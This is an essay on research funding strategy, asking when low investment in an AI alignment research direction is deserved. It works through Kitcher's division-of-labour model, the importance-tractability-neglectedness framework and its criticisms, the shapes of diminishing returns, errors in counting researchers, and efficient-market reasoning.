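# When Low Investment in an Alignment Research Direction Is Deserved

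## What counts as low investment, and what would make it deserved

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Some researchers examine the internals of trained models to see how they compute their answers. Others design training methods, or tests that might expose a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. A small number work on the mathematics of goal-directed agents. Each area contains several research directions, which are lines of work with a shared question and method, narrower than a field and broader than a single project. Some directions have whole teams at the largest AI companies, while others have only two or three people and an occasional grant. A funder or researcher considering one of the small directions has to decide whether others have left it alone by mistake or for a good reason.

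AI companies, philanthropists and governments pay for alignment research. The companies employ few safety researchers directly; *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The grantmakers in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $0.55 billion in 2025, and its estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Those totals count some money twice, where one funder gives through another, and alignment research gets only part of the money because they cover all of AI safety, including policy work. Future giving depends heavily on the value of AI companies, as *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*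 (Stan, 2026) reported. Governments contribute less, often alongside companies and philanthropists. The Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute among its backers, awarded over £27 million to some 60 projects in its first round. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the fund's money, according to the UK government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026).

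### Low compared with what

A small share of total funding does not by itself show that a research direction needs more money. An imaginary direction that receives $4 million a year would have about 0.2 percent of the $1.8 billion above. The average grant in the Alignment Project's first round was roughly £450,000, a far smaller share, but that does not mean all 60 projects need more money. The share also depends on how finely the field is divided. If the imaginary direction were split into two equal halves with separate names, each would look twice as neglected, even though nobody's work had changed.

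A second comparison is between a direction's share of the money and its importance. For example, a direction might address a twentieth of the total risk from misaligned AI but get a five-hundredth of the money. This comparison is more informative because it includes importance, but it is only valid if money should be proportional to importance, and there is no general reason why it should be. Ten people may be enough to solve an important problem, or it may be so hard that even a thousand would make no progress.

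Whether to invest in a direction depends on how it compares with the best other use of the same researchers and money. The best alternative can differ between decision-makers. A foundation that can fund anything from theory to policy has different alternatives from a mathematician choosing between two problems, so the same direction could be a good choice for the mathematician and a poor one for the foundation.

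### Deserved neglect

An allocation of people and money is right when nobody could move a researcher or a dollar from one direction to another and do more good. What counts is the marginal return, the good that the next researcher or dollar does, as opposed to the average so far. Deserved neglect is therefore low investment that is right because the next unit of resources would do more good elsewhere. Low investment that fails this test is an oversight, in the ordinary sense of something overlooked. (People who work on AI also use that word for the supervision of AI systems, which is a different matter.)

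Under this definition, a valuable direction can deserve its neglect, and a productive one can have taken too many people. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised researchers who pursue ambitious problems even though jobs and funding pull them the other way. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, had probably been bad for the field overall because of the opportunity cost of the people who worked on it. This could be true even if the research found out a good deal. The claim is hard to check because it depends on what those people would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe and Shlegeris did not estimate.

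### Kitcher's model

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher gave the problem a mathematical form in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all choose it. "They are still working on the problem," Kitcher writes, because in the story only the guesswork would have succeeded. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community failed because nobody tried the other method.

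Kitcher attaches to each method a return function, which gives the chance that the method succeeds when n people work on it. In the simpler of two versions the function is p(1 − e^(−kn)). The ceiling p is the chance of success with unlimited labour, and k sets how quickly the chance climbs towards that ceiling. The first worker adds the most and each later worker adds less. For a community of N workers and two methods with ceilings p₁ and p₂ and the same k, the best number to put on the first method is

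n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

This comes from setting the gain from one more worker on the first method, p₁ke^(−kn), equal to the gain from one more on the second, p₂ke^(−k(N−n)), and solving for n. If the result is larger than N, everyone should work on the first method.

For example, say a main direction succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − e^(−n/20)) when n researchers work on it, a long shot succeeds with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−m/20)) when m researchers work on it, and the total value is the sum of the two. Here k is 1/20, so the formula assigns N/2 + 13.9 people to the main direction and N/2 − 13.9 to the long shot. In a field of fewer than about 28 researchers, the second number is negative, so nobody should work on the long shot.

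| Researchers in the field | Best number on the main direction | Best number on the long shot | Total value with everyone on the main direction | Total value at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 34 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 64 | 36 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

In the field of 20, the twentieth researcher on the main direction adds about 0.015 to the total and would add about 0.010 as the first on the long shot, so the neglect of the long shot is deserved. In a field of 100 with everybody on the main direction, the hundredth researcher adds about 0.0003 and would do some 35 times as much good on the long shot, though the long shot itself is the same in both cases. Six people on it is the right number for a field of 40, but a field of 100 that left it at six would reach a total of 0.84 instead of 0.93.

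The best split is not proportional to the two ceilings either. A funder who gave the long shot a fifth of the researchers because it has a fifth of the promise would assign it 4 out of 20, 8 out of 40 and 20 out of 100. The first two numbers are too high and the third is much too low. This dependence on the total number of researchers matters in practice for alignment, because philanthropic money for AI safety looks set to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. A funder who correctly turned a direction down two years ago may have to reconsider it, even if it has produced no new results.

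Adding the two chances together is a simplification, which Kitcher justifies by assuming that the two methods never both succeed. If they instead succeed or fail independently, and a second success is worth nothing, the long shot adds value only when the main direction fails. With the same return functions, the best allocation then has nobody on the long shot in a field of 40 and about 22 people on it in a field of 100. A large enough field still justifies work on the long shot, but it must reach about 55 researchers, rather than 28, before the long shot deserves its first researcher. How much investment a neglected direction deserves therefore depends a good deal on whether it would replace the main one or add something to it.

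In Kitcher's other version of the return function, returns rise slowly at first, faster once enough people are working on the method, and then level off as it becomes saturated. Some research surely works like this, for instance where a group must build shared tools before anybody can run an experiment. If such a direction needs 30 people to reach its ceiling, the first contributes about a three-hundredth of the full value rather than a thirtieth. A funder who tests the direction by imagining one extra researcher will always reject it. The funder needs to imagine moving a whole team instead. Kitcher remarks that laboratory directors may rescue a large community from this trap because they can take their students with them when they switch methods.

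Without anybody directing them, Kitcher's chemists miss the best split because each wants to use the method most likely to be right. He compares them with chemists who only want a prize, and who each have an equal chance of winning it if their method succeeds. Prize-seekers have a reason to leave a crowded method, and under some conditions they come close to the best split. But with the numbers above, none of them would choose the long shot in the field of 40, and only about 7 would in the field of 100, where 36 should. They stay because a person on the crowded direction keeps an equal share in its likely success even when that person's own work adds next to nothing. Low investment in a long shot is therefore roughly what we should expect from ambitious people, whether or not it is deserved.

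Prize-seekers also have to know what everybody else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal payoffs and equal ceilings, one of which needed more people to reach its ceiling. They scattered the scientists over a surface on which distance represented lack of communication, then reduced how far each could see others' choices. When the scientists could see everyone's choices, at about 24 units, they divided efficiently between the projects. At 12 units or less, a majority chose the easier project, a severe misallocation for a community of that size, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. These distances don't correspond to anything measurable in a real field, but the likely mechanism is familiar: a scientist who sees only a few colleagues behaves as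 if the field were small, and in a small field it is right to leave the harder project alone.

### Six justifications

Nobody knows the return functions of real alignment directions, and Muldoon and Weisberg found that people in the model are also misallocated when they don't know those functions. Many funders use the ITN framework, which ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Another approach is to ask what could make the marginal return low for a particular direction. Six answers would justify leaving a direction alone, and it makes sense to check them from easiest to hardest.

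1. The direction is unlikely to matter. Even complete success would change nothing that AI developers or governments do. Checking this takes little more than writing down the direction's theory of change, the chain of steps by which a result would reduce harm, and looking for a step that fails.
2. Others will cover it. If mainstream machine learning researchers will do the work for their own reasons, a grant has little counterfactual value, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. This check requires some reading of recent papers and some thought about who profits from the result.
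3. It is intractable. In the terms of the model, the ceiling is low or the climb towards it is very slow. The long shot in the field of 20 is a mild case. One has to find out who tried before, with what resources, and why they stopped.
4. It is premature. The same work would cost less or succeed more often in a few years, once better models or tools exist. A judgement on this needs a forecast, both of the tools and of how much time is left to use them.
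5. It is harmful. Safety research can have a capabilities externality, the side effect of making AI systems more powerful or bringing powerful AI sooner. Informed people disagree about the size of this effect, and nobody can withdraw a result once it has spread.
6. It cannot absorb more money. The direction may be excellent and still lack people able to turn another million dollars into good work within the year. To learn its absorptive capacity a funder has to talk to the people who would do the work, usually with a budget on the table.

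The order is a default, and a funder who already suspects serious harm should look into that first, however much work that takes. Some justifications also last longer than others. A direction that is premature or short of people now may no longer be in two years, but one whose success would change nothing will stay that way until somebody finds a use for the result.

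## Estimating what the next dollar would do, and why neglectedness is a poor substitute

Each of the six justifications for low investment is a reason the marginal return would be low, so a funder would ideally estimate that return directly. This is hard for research, and many people look at neglectedness instead because a direction with few people in it probably has good work left to do. They usually make this argument precise with the ITN framework, which Coefficient Giving created and 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, turned into a formula.

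### Three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done by an extra dollar or person into three factors. It uses the names scale and solvability for importance and tractability. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that solvability used to be a qualitative score, which *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* replaced with the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. That might be 10 to 100 percent for an easy problem and 1 percent for a slow one. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the framework, writes the factors out as ratios:

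- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three together cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", which leaves good done per extra dollar, or the marginal return. Neglectedness is one divided by the resources already there, so an extra dollar is a 1 percent increase on $100 but a 0.0001 percent increase on $1 million.

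In symbols, let V be the value of solving the whole problem and f(R) the fraction solved with resources R. The marginal return is V × f′(R), where f′ is the slope of f, and the framework rewrites it as

V × [R × f′(R)] × [1/R]

with importance, tractability and neglectedness in that order. So far this is true of any smooth curve and says nothing in favour of neglected directions. The case for them needs an assumption about the curve, and the usual one is that benefit grows with the logarithm of resources, so that every doubling solves the same share of the problem. Then f(R) = a + c ln R, where a and c are constants, and the slope is c/R. Tractability equals c however many people are already at work, and the marginal return is cV/R. If two directions have the same c, the better one is the one with more importance per unit of resources already spent.

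Suppose a small direction has importance 100 and 10 researchers, and a large one has importance 300 and 100 researchers. Dividing importance by the number of researchers gives 10 for the small direction and 3 for the large one, so the next researcher does about 3.3 times as much good in the small direction. A difference in tractability could cancel this advantage, for example if doubling the effort solved 3 percent of the small direction's problem and 10 percent of the large one's.

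The advantage also shrinks as people move. With 110 researchers in total and equal tractability, the best split is 27.5 in the small direction and 82.5 in the large one, which matches the 1:3 ratio of their importance. In this special case, funding in proportion to importance is correct.

### Where the logarithm comes from

In essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns from a simple model of a field. The field contains many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. Harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones, and no single problem is worth far more than the rest. If ten problems take a month each, ten take ten months each and ten take a hundred months each, researchers who start with the easiest spend 10 months on the first ten, 100 on the next ten and 1,000 on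 the last ten. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before and does the same amount of good.

Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on all its problems at once. The field had 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the marginal return. In his model the marginal return fell by a factor of only 1.4, though it fell by a factor of 1.9 with 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty. The logarithmic approximation therefore still roughly holds when researchers can't tell which problems are easy, but returns may diminish more slowly than it implies.

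Some evidence from real fields fits logarithmic returns, which would make output grow linearly when resources grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found this pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. New drug approvals in the United States have also grown roughly linearly while spending rose exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt grants that this may have other causes. Both examples come from big, established fields, whereas a neglected alignment direction is usually new. Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic law to break down at the very start and the very end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted first-rate contributors and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones.

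The difference matters a lot for the example. A convenient family of curves has a marginal return proportional to V/R^η, where η (eta) measures how steeply returns diminish. For the logarithm, η is 1, and for the square root it is 0.5. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient Giving defaults to logarithmic returns for its grantmaking but used η = 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to scale of GiveWell, which recommends charities mostly in global health.

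| Curve | Small direction (100, 10 researchers) | Large direction (300, 100 researchers) | Small relative to large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, η = 1 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Square root, η = 0.5 | 31.6 | 30 | 1.05 |
| η = 0.375 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 0.79 |

*Only the ratio in the last column is comparable between rows.*

With a square-root curve, the small direction's advantage almost disappears, and with GiveWell's figure the crowded direction is better. The two are equally good at about η = 0.48. GiveWell's figure was estimated for health charities, so there is no particular reason to apply it to alignment research, but nobody knows the right figure for alignment either. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) argues that returns usually diminish less steeply than people think, which would make the lower rows of the table more realistic.

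The algebra is still correct. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft defending the formal version, points out that the product is the chain rule from calculus and holds for a curve of any shape. With square-root returns, the share of the problem that a doubling solves is about 3.2 times as large for the large direction as for the small one, and entering those two tractabilities gives the right answer. The mistake is to give both directions the same tractability because nothing is known about either. The draft concedes that people rarely know the curve, so its defence shows that the formula is correct but doesn't make it much easier to use in practice.

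There is an argument for guessing that problems are equally tractable. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10 percent of it. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress, and few solvable problems seem that hard. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved after one doubling, and few important problems are that easy. The tractability of most problems should therefore fall within a hundredfold range. This argument assumes that the problem has a solution and that somebody knows how to start, both of which are often in doubt for a neglected research direction. Even if both are true, a hundredfold range is far wider than the 3.3 to 1 advantage in the example.

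### Estimating the return directly

Because the terms cancel, a funder who knows all three factors already knows the good done per extra dollar, and did not need to work out the factors. *Against neglectedness* compares including the middle terms to multiplying and dividing by the number of "dragons in Westeros". Oesterheld (2017) makes a similar but milder point in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*: under idealised definitions the product equals expected value, but the three factors are then no longer heuristics, and people probably don't use them that way.

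80,000 Hours replies that direct estimates are often extremely hard, for example in original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. A person may have no idea what $1,000 would do for alignment but some idea of what twice as many researchers would do. This defence is fair for very broad problems but weaker for a direction with ten researchers, where doubling means hiring ten more. To guess what the new hires would achieve, we have to consider who they are and what they would work on, and a direct estimate requires little more than that. 80,000 Hours also says that solvability is typically the hardest factor to score and often rests on judgement.

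One can sometimes estimate tractability from a field's track record. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medical research: if its resources grow by 3 percent a year and it adds six months of healthy life every decade, then each 3 percent increase adds about 0.6 months. Similarly, if total effort in an alignment direction grew by 30 percent a year while researchers solved 2 percent of the problem each year, doubling the effort would solve about 5.3 percent of it. But this method requires a measure of progress, and a direction with only three papers hardly has one.

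A direct estimate starts from a particular grant. Suppose $1 million would pay four researchers for a year to develop a test for hidden goals in AI models. The funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the test works and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that a major developer adopts it. Adoption would be worth 20 units of value, and there is a 40 percent chance that somebody else would have produced the test in time anyway. The expected value is

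0.20 × 0.25 × 20 × 0.60 = 0.6 units

If the best alternative grant yields 0.5 units per $1 million, this one is slightly better. The funder can also calculate the break-even probability. The grant matches the alternative if the test has about a one in six chance of working, and it is easier to ask a specialist whether one in six is plausible than to ask for a probability without a starting figure.

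These numbers are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of several. But a critic can dispute each of them separately, and a year later the funder can see which were wrong. The number of people working in the direction affects the estimate only through the 40 percent, and through the 20 percent if earlier researchers have already tried the easier tests.

### Empty directions

The formula fails when nobody works on a direction, even though the true marginal return may be ordinary. Any increase from zero is an infinite percentage increase, so calculating tractability involves dividing by infinity and calculating neglectedness involves dividing by zero. *Against neglectedness* concludes that a problem nobody has worked on would count as unsolvable or have undefined solvability.

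Dividing importance by resources is misleading when resources are close to zero, as well as undefined at zero. The second problem alone might be dismissed as an edge case, since economists also use elasticities that have no value at zero. But if one person spends an hour a week, or a fortieth of a full-time job, on a direction with an importance of just 1, the ratio is 40. That is four times the figure for the small direction in the example, and halving the person's hours would double it. The first money in an empty direction may also have to cover set-up costs before it produces any research.

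80,000 Hours assumes that every problem gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This is sensible for problems on the scale of a disease, because some group is probably working on them. It is too coarse for research directions, because it would give the same score to a direction with one average grant from the Alignment Project and a direction with no funding.

### Problems that pay only when someone finishes them

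A half-complete vaccine protects nobody. *Against neglectedness* uses the term "clustered value problems" for cases like this, where nearly all the benefit comes at the end, and it includes AI alignment if any remaining flaw could be disastrous. Somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones before there is any benefit, so the essay argues that each hour of work is equally valuable and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

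Some research is worth nothing until someone finishes it. Suppose a mathematical guarantee about an AI system's behaviour takes 100 researcher-years and is worth 100 units when complete. If other people will supply 95 years, a funder who adds the last five gains all 100 units, or 20 per year added. If the others will stop at 60, a funder who adds 30 gains nothing. In this case the more crowded direction is the better one to fund, which is the opposite of what the neglectedness heuristic implies.

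Uncertainty about difficulty restores some of the case for neglectedness. If the guarantee could take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to be the one that finishes it, then each doubling adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Expected value then follows the same logarithmic curve, and Cotton-Barratt reaches the same conclusion about single problems of unknown difficulty. But this assumes we know almost nothing about the problem. No one who knew what it takes to vaccinate billions of people would have expected much from raising a vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million. Similarly, a researcher who can list the missing lemmas should use that list to estimate how much work remains.

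Alignment research directions differ in how useful partial success would be. A better method for catching deceptive answers can be useful even if it catches only some of them, while a proof with a missing step may give no assurance at all. It therefore makes sense to ask early on how useful partial success would be in a given direction.

### S-shaped returns

Between these extremes are directions where returns first rise and then diminish, as in Kitcher's second return function. In these cases, a more neglected direction need not have a higher marginal return. Suppose that solving a problem completely is worth 100 units and that n researchers solve the fraction n²/(n² + 900) of it. The third researcher adds about 0.55 units, the eighteenth about 2.2 and the sixty-first about 0.52. A newcomer therefore does almost the same amount of good whether two people or sixty already work on the problem,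 a thirtyfold difference in neglectedness.

The return per researcher also depends on the size of the grant. Paying for one researcher to join the first two yields 0.55 units, while paying for 28 yields almost 50 units, or nearly 1.8 per researcher. A small change in the estimate can therefore change the right grant from nothing to a whole team, whereas with steadily diminishing returns it would change the right grant only slightly. Funders who can each afford only a few salaries also need to agree on which direction to back, for example by making their pledges conditional on one another.

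In an essay on how neglectedness misleads, Feng claims that most real-world returns are S-shaped. Feng expects diminishing returts where benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets against malaria, and increasing returns where early work makes later work more valuable. The main example is solar power, which supplies only about 7 percent of the world's electricity even though renewable energy, mostly solar, attracted $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Feng argues that more investment in solar will lower costs and build up the industries around it.

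These figures show that solar power has room to grow, but not that the next billion dollars will do more good than the last. Each doubling of an industry's production often lowers costs by a fixed percentage, which Cotton-Barratt explains by logarithmic returns to learning and breakthroughs that multiply one another's effects. The same history can therefore look like diminishing returns in knowledge and increasing returns in use. 80,000 Hours gives a stronger reason to take S-curves seriously here. Although it holds that diminishing returns are the norm, it allows that increasing returns might occur at very small scales within a problem area, which would include three people working on one alignment question.

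### What a headcount is still good for

Some people who work on prioritisation would drop neglectedness as a separate factor and judge importance and tractability at the current margin. They see the number of people in an area as only a rough proxy for tractability. If many people have worked there, they have probably taken the best opportunities, but they may have spent their time badly and left the best ones. The world spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, but a funder who ruled out science as too crowded would have missed the Nobel Prize-winning work on designing proteins by computer that Coefficient Giving supported.

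Defenders of neglectedness answer that this part of science may itself have been neglected, since every neglected area belongs to some larger area that isn't. Counting people in sub-areas would then have helped to find it. The discussion of *Everything is neglected* makes a similar point about climate work, where comparisons between specific sub-areas are more meaningful. So the disagreement is partly about how broad an area to count. The count is most useful at the level of a research direction, because one can infer very little about a particular question in machine learning from the fact that the whole field is crowded.

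Another reply is that a funder with 200 possible directions can find out in a few days roughly how many people work on each, but cannot make 200 careful estimates of marginal return. If the funder has no other information, it is sensible to look first at the important directions with few people. Critics mostly accept this, but object when people still use the count as a reason to fund a direction after they have looked at it.

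A headcount might also indicate whether somebody else will do the work. A grant to an important and tractable direction can still achieve nothing if other funders were about to pay for the same project. Feng treats this as a separate argument for neglectedness and adds that a grant to an unfashionable area may attract other donors, while one more grant to a popular area is less likely to. Both effects are real, but they depend on what others will do in future, and present spending is weak evidence of that because a direction nobody works on now may become popular next year.

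Money and people also have to be counted separately. A reply in the comments on *Against neglectedness* suggests measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times talent. If benefit grows with the logarithm of effective resources, then extra funding doesn't change the value of adding a researcher. Quadrupling the money while the number of researchers stays the same doubles what each new researcher adds to effective resources, but it also halves the value of each unit. A researcher should then divide importance by the number of people, and a funder should divide it by the amount of money, so a direction can be crowded for researchers and still neglected for funders, or the reverse.

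For an individual, aptitude may matter more than either headcount. 80,000 Hours notes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Someone unusually good at the large direction's work should not leave it for a 3.3 to 1 advantage based on two headcounts.

### Errors in the numbers

The most damaging error is to define a direction broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when counting its resources. In the example, the large direction has importance 300 and 100 researchers, or 3 per researcher. Suppose only 10 of them use the direction's name for their work, and the other 90 work on the same problem under other names. An advocate who counts only the 10 gets 300/10 = 30. This makes the large direction look three times as good as the small one, when the correct figures make it less than a third as good.

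80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. The advocate can count all 100 researchers, or can count only the 10 and reduce the importance to what their method could achieve. If that is a tenth of the total, the answer is again 30/10 = 3. Consistent boundaries also stop the advocate from making a direction look more neglected by splitting it, because each half then has half the importance.

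Incomplete counts cause the same error, but it is harder to notice. A funder who knows about the philanthropic grants but not the teams inside companies might count all 10 people in the small direction and only 20 of the 100 in the large one. The large direction would then score 15 and rank above the small one. Counting only one country or one year can cause the same error if it captures most of one direction and little of another.

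People also often leave out past work. They usually count only current researchers, but the logarithmic argument concerns all the effort ever invested. If the 10 researchers in the small direction have been there for ten years and the 100 in the large one started a year ago, each direction has had 100 researcher-years. The small direction then scores 1 and the large one 3, so the large one is three times as good. The current count is a fair substitute only when both directions have grown at about the same rate. Even the full total can mislead in alignment, because new models may allow experiments that earlier researchers could not run.

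Some of the relevant work comes from people with other aims. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where general biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress. It leaves this indirect work out of neglectedness and corrects for it under solvability, because doubling a small dedicated effort achieves less when others have already tried the promising approaches. Anyone who gives every direction the same solvability skips that correction and ignores the indirect work entirely.

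Tractability is also easy to exaggerate by widening the problem. Suppose an advocate expands the small direction to include related questions that are a thousand times as important but on which nobody can make progress. Its importance rises to about 100,000 and its headcount stays at 10. If the advocate then cuts the tractability estimate a hundredfold, the most that the hundredfold rule of thumb seems to require, the score rises from 10 to about 100, even though the same ten people would do the same work. The remedy is to count only the part of the problem that the direction's methods could solve with unlimited resources.

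A last error is to count neglect three times. When a direction has few researchers, an evaluator may raise its neglectedness score, and then also raise its importance score because nobody has solved the problem and its tractability score because the easy work remains. Doubling each score multiplies the total by eight. An evaluator comparing two directions can avoid this by judging importance and tractability as if both had the same number of researchers, and using the actual numbers only at the end.

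### When to use the heuristic and when to drop it

80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in differences of four points (a factor of 100) or more, and treats differences of three points (a factor of about 30) or fewer as a close call. Its scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times as pressing as another, but it does not believe differences that large. The 3.3 to 1 advantage in the example is worth about one point, so by this standard the two directions are tied. That is reasonable, given how easily a different curve or a miscount reversed their ranking.

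When there are too many directions to examine one by one, a funder should therefore use importance divided by resources to decide where to look. The directions should be similar in kind and breadth, with importance and spending measured within the same boundaries. Directions that score a hundredth of the best score or less can wait, and the rest belong on an unranked shortlist.

Once somebody can say whom the money would pay and what they would do, the funder can estimate its effect directly and should drop the neglectedness heuristic. The funder should drop it even earlier if nobody is working on the direction, if the work needs a whole team to get started, or if it is useful only when complete. After that, the number of people in a direction should not count for or against it in itself, but it still helps to estimate whether the easy work is gone and whether somebody else would do the rest.

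## What the absence of other people tells you

When few people work on a direction, the easy work may still be available, or other people may have looked at the direction and decided against it. The second possibility leads to efficient-market reasoning, the inference that an untaken opportunity is probably poor because somebody would already have taken a good one. How much this should lower a funder's opinion of the direction depends on who the other people were and what they could have done.

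### The inference as arithmetic

Suppose that a funder, before learning who works on a direction, thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is good, meaning that it would beat the best alternative use of the money. Five competent evaluators have had the chance to take it up. Each would have taken up a good direction with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and none would have taken up a bad one. If the direction is good, all five pass it over with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If it is bad, they are certain to. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an unworked direction is good is

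(0.2 × 0.17) / (0.2 × 0.17 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.04

Finding nobody working on the direction therefore cuts the probability that it is good from 20 percent to about 4 percent. To get back to 20 percent, the funder would need private evidence that is about six times as likely if the direction is good as if it is bad.

The result depends heavily on whether the five evaluators judged independently. If they share one view, perhaps because they all trust the same senior researcher, they count as a single evaluator, so the 0.17 becomes 0.7 and the probability falls only to about 15 percent. If they are equally likely to share one view or to have judged independently, it falls to about 10 percent.

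Real evaluators also take up some bad directions. Suppose each evaluator takes up a bad direction with probability 0.1. If all five refuse a direction, it has a 7 percent chance of being good. If exactly one takes it up, the chance is about 22 percent, slightly higher than before any of them evaluated it. So "nobody works on this" and "hardly anybody works on this" can lead to quite different conclusions, though an advocate may treat them as the same claim.

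Funders can easily count the absence of other people twice. A funder who estimated a 20 percent chance of success from how other neglected directions turned out has already accounted for the neglect, and should not lower the estimate again because of it.

### What the inference needs

The evaluators' silence is evidence against a direction only if they looked at it, could judge it, were free to take it up and would have gained by doing so. The 0.3 in the example is the chance that all four conditions hold for a good direction. If their separate chances were 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the product would be 0.05. Five independent evaluators would then lower the probability that the direction is good only from 20 to 16 percent, about as much as one evaluator does in the original example.

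In alignment research, few people may have considered a neglected direction. Most philanthropic money for the field comes from Coefficient Giving, so a direction that its staff never considered has had little chance of a grant. There was also almost no common knowledge of what researchers had abandoned, or why, according to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a directory of research in the field. A newcomer who finds no papers on an idea can't tell whether ten people rejected it or nobody thought of it.

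Competent people can also judge badly, even in established fields. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study of Australian grant panels which found that 59 percent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out on funding with different reviewers. Alignment evaluators probably have a harder task, because much of the work concerns AI systems nobody has built yet, so they can seldom check their earlier judgements against results.

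Some people don't work on a direction or fund it because they can't, so their absence is weak evidence about its merit. A researcher at an AI company may like an idea but have to work on the company's priorities, and an independent researcher may lack the computing power to test it. Some funders only make large grants or only support registered charities.

Alignment differs most from a stock market in the last condition, gain. A trader can make money from an underpriced share, but a funder who finds an underfunded alignment direction gets a better world and perhaps some reputation, and nobody goes bankrupt by missing it. Companies are a partial exception because some alignment work makes their products more useful. The absence of company researchers is therefore stronger evidence against a direction that would be profitable if it worked.

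### How far alignment researchers share one view

The best available evidence on alignment researchers' shared beliefs is a survey of about 125 of them by AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents were most excited about evaluations of AI models and about interpretability, and least excited about theoretical work. They also predicted this ranking accurately when asked what the community as a whole believed.

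That is some evidence that alignment evaluators should count as fewer independent judges than their number. People who know the common ranking can follow it, and a researcher who needs a job has a reason to do so. But researchers would also agree if they had each examined the evidence and reached the right answer. The same respondents badly mispredicted one another on other questions. For example, most did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did, so they do not simply repeat what they take to be the common view.

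Respondents generally did not think current research covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues take this as support for pursuing neglected approaches, which is AE Studio's own research programme. The respondents' answer weakens efficient-market reasoning, because the people who would have had to examine the missing approaches say that gaps remain. But it doesn't show which gaps are worth filling. A researcher can believe the field is missing something important and still think nine out of ten unexplored ideas are bad.

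AE Studio recruited nearly all the survey's respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, so the sample may make the field look more uniform than it is. The survey is also from early 2024, before much of the recent growth in funding.

### Markets that are wrong but offer no profit

*Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, extends the idea of an efficient market to the question of where altruists should expect to find neglected opportunities. In an efficient market, other traders have already acted on everything you know, so you can't predict the average direction in which a price will move, and you can beat the market only by luck.

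Yudkowsky contrasts this with a housing market in which 20,000 overconfident buyers compete for 10,000 houses. Prices may be plainly too high, but a sceptic has no way to bet against a particular house, so the error persists. The market is inefficient but inexploitable, because nobody can profit from knowing about the error. Underpricing is rarer, since any investor who notices an underpriced house can buy it.

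As with houses, nobody can bet against a fashionable research direction, so it can remain overfunded even when many people know that it is. An underfunded direction looks more like a cheap house that somebody should have bought, but only if potential funders want what it offers. Yudkowsky therefore asks separately whether a system is adequate, meaning that it takes the opportunities that would do the most good for their cost.

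A system can be inadequate even when everybody in it competes hard. In the book's example, academics want citations and grantmakers want prestige, so a project that would save many lives but earn little of either doesn't get done. One altruistic researcher would be enough to start the project if the grantmakers cared about lives, but when neither group does, an altruist in one can't find a partner in the other. Many alignment researchers and funders do want to reduce risk, so a single obstacle should not keep people from working on a good direction for long. An advocate who blames bad incentives for a direction's neglect should be able to name both the obstacle for researchers and the obstacle for funders.

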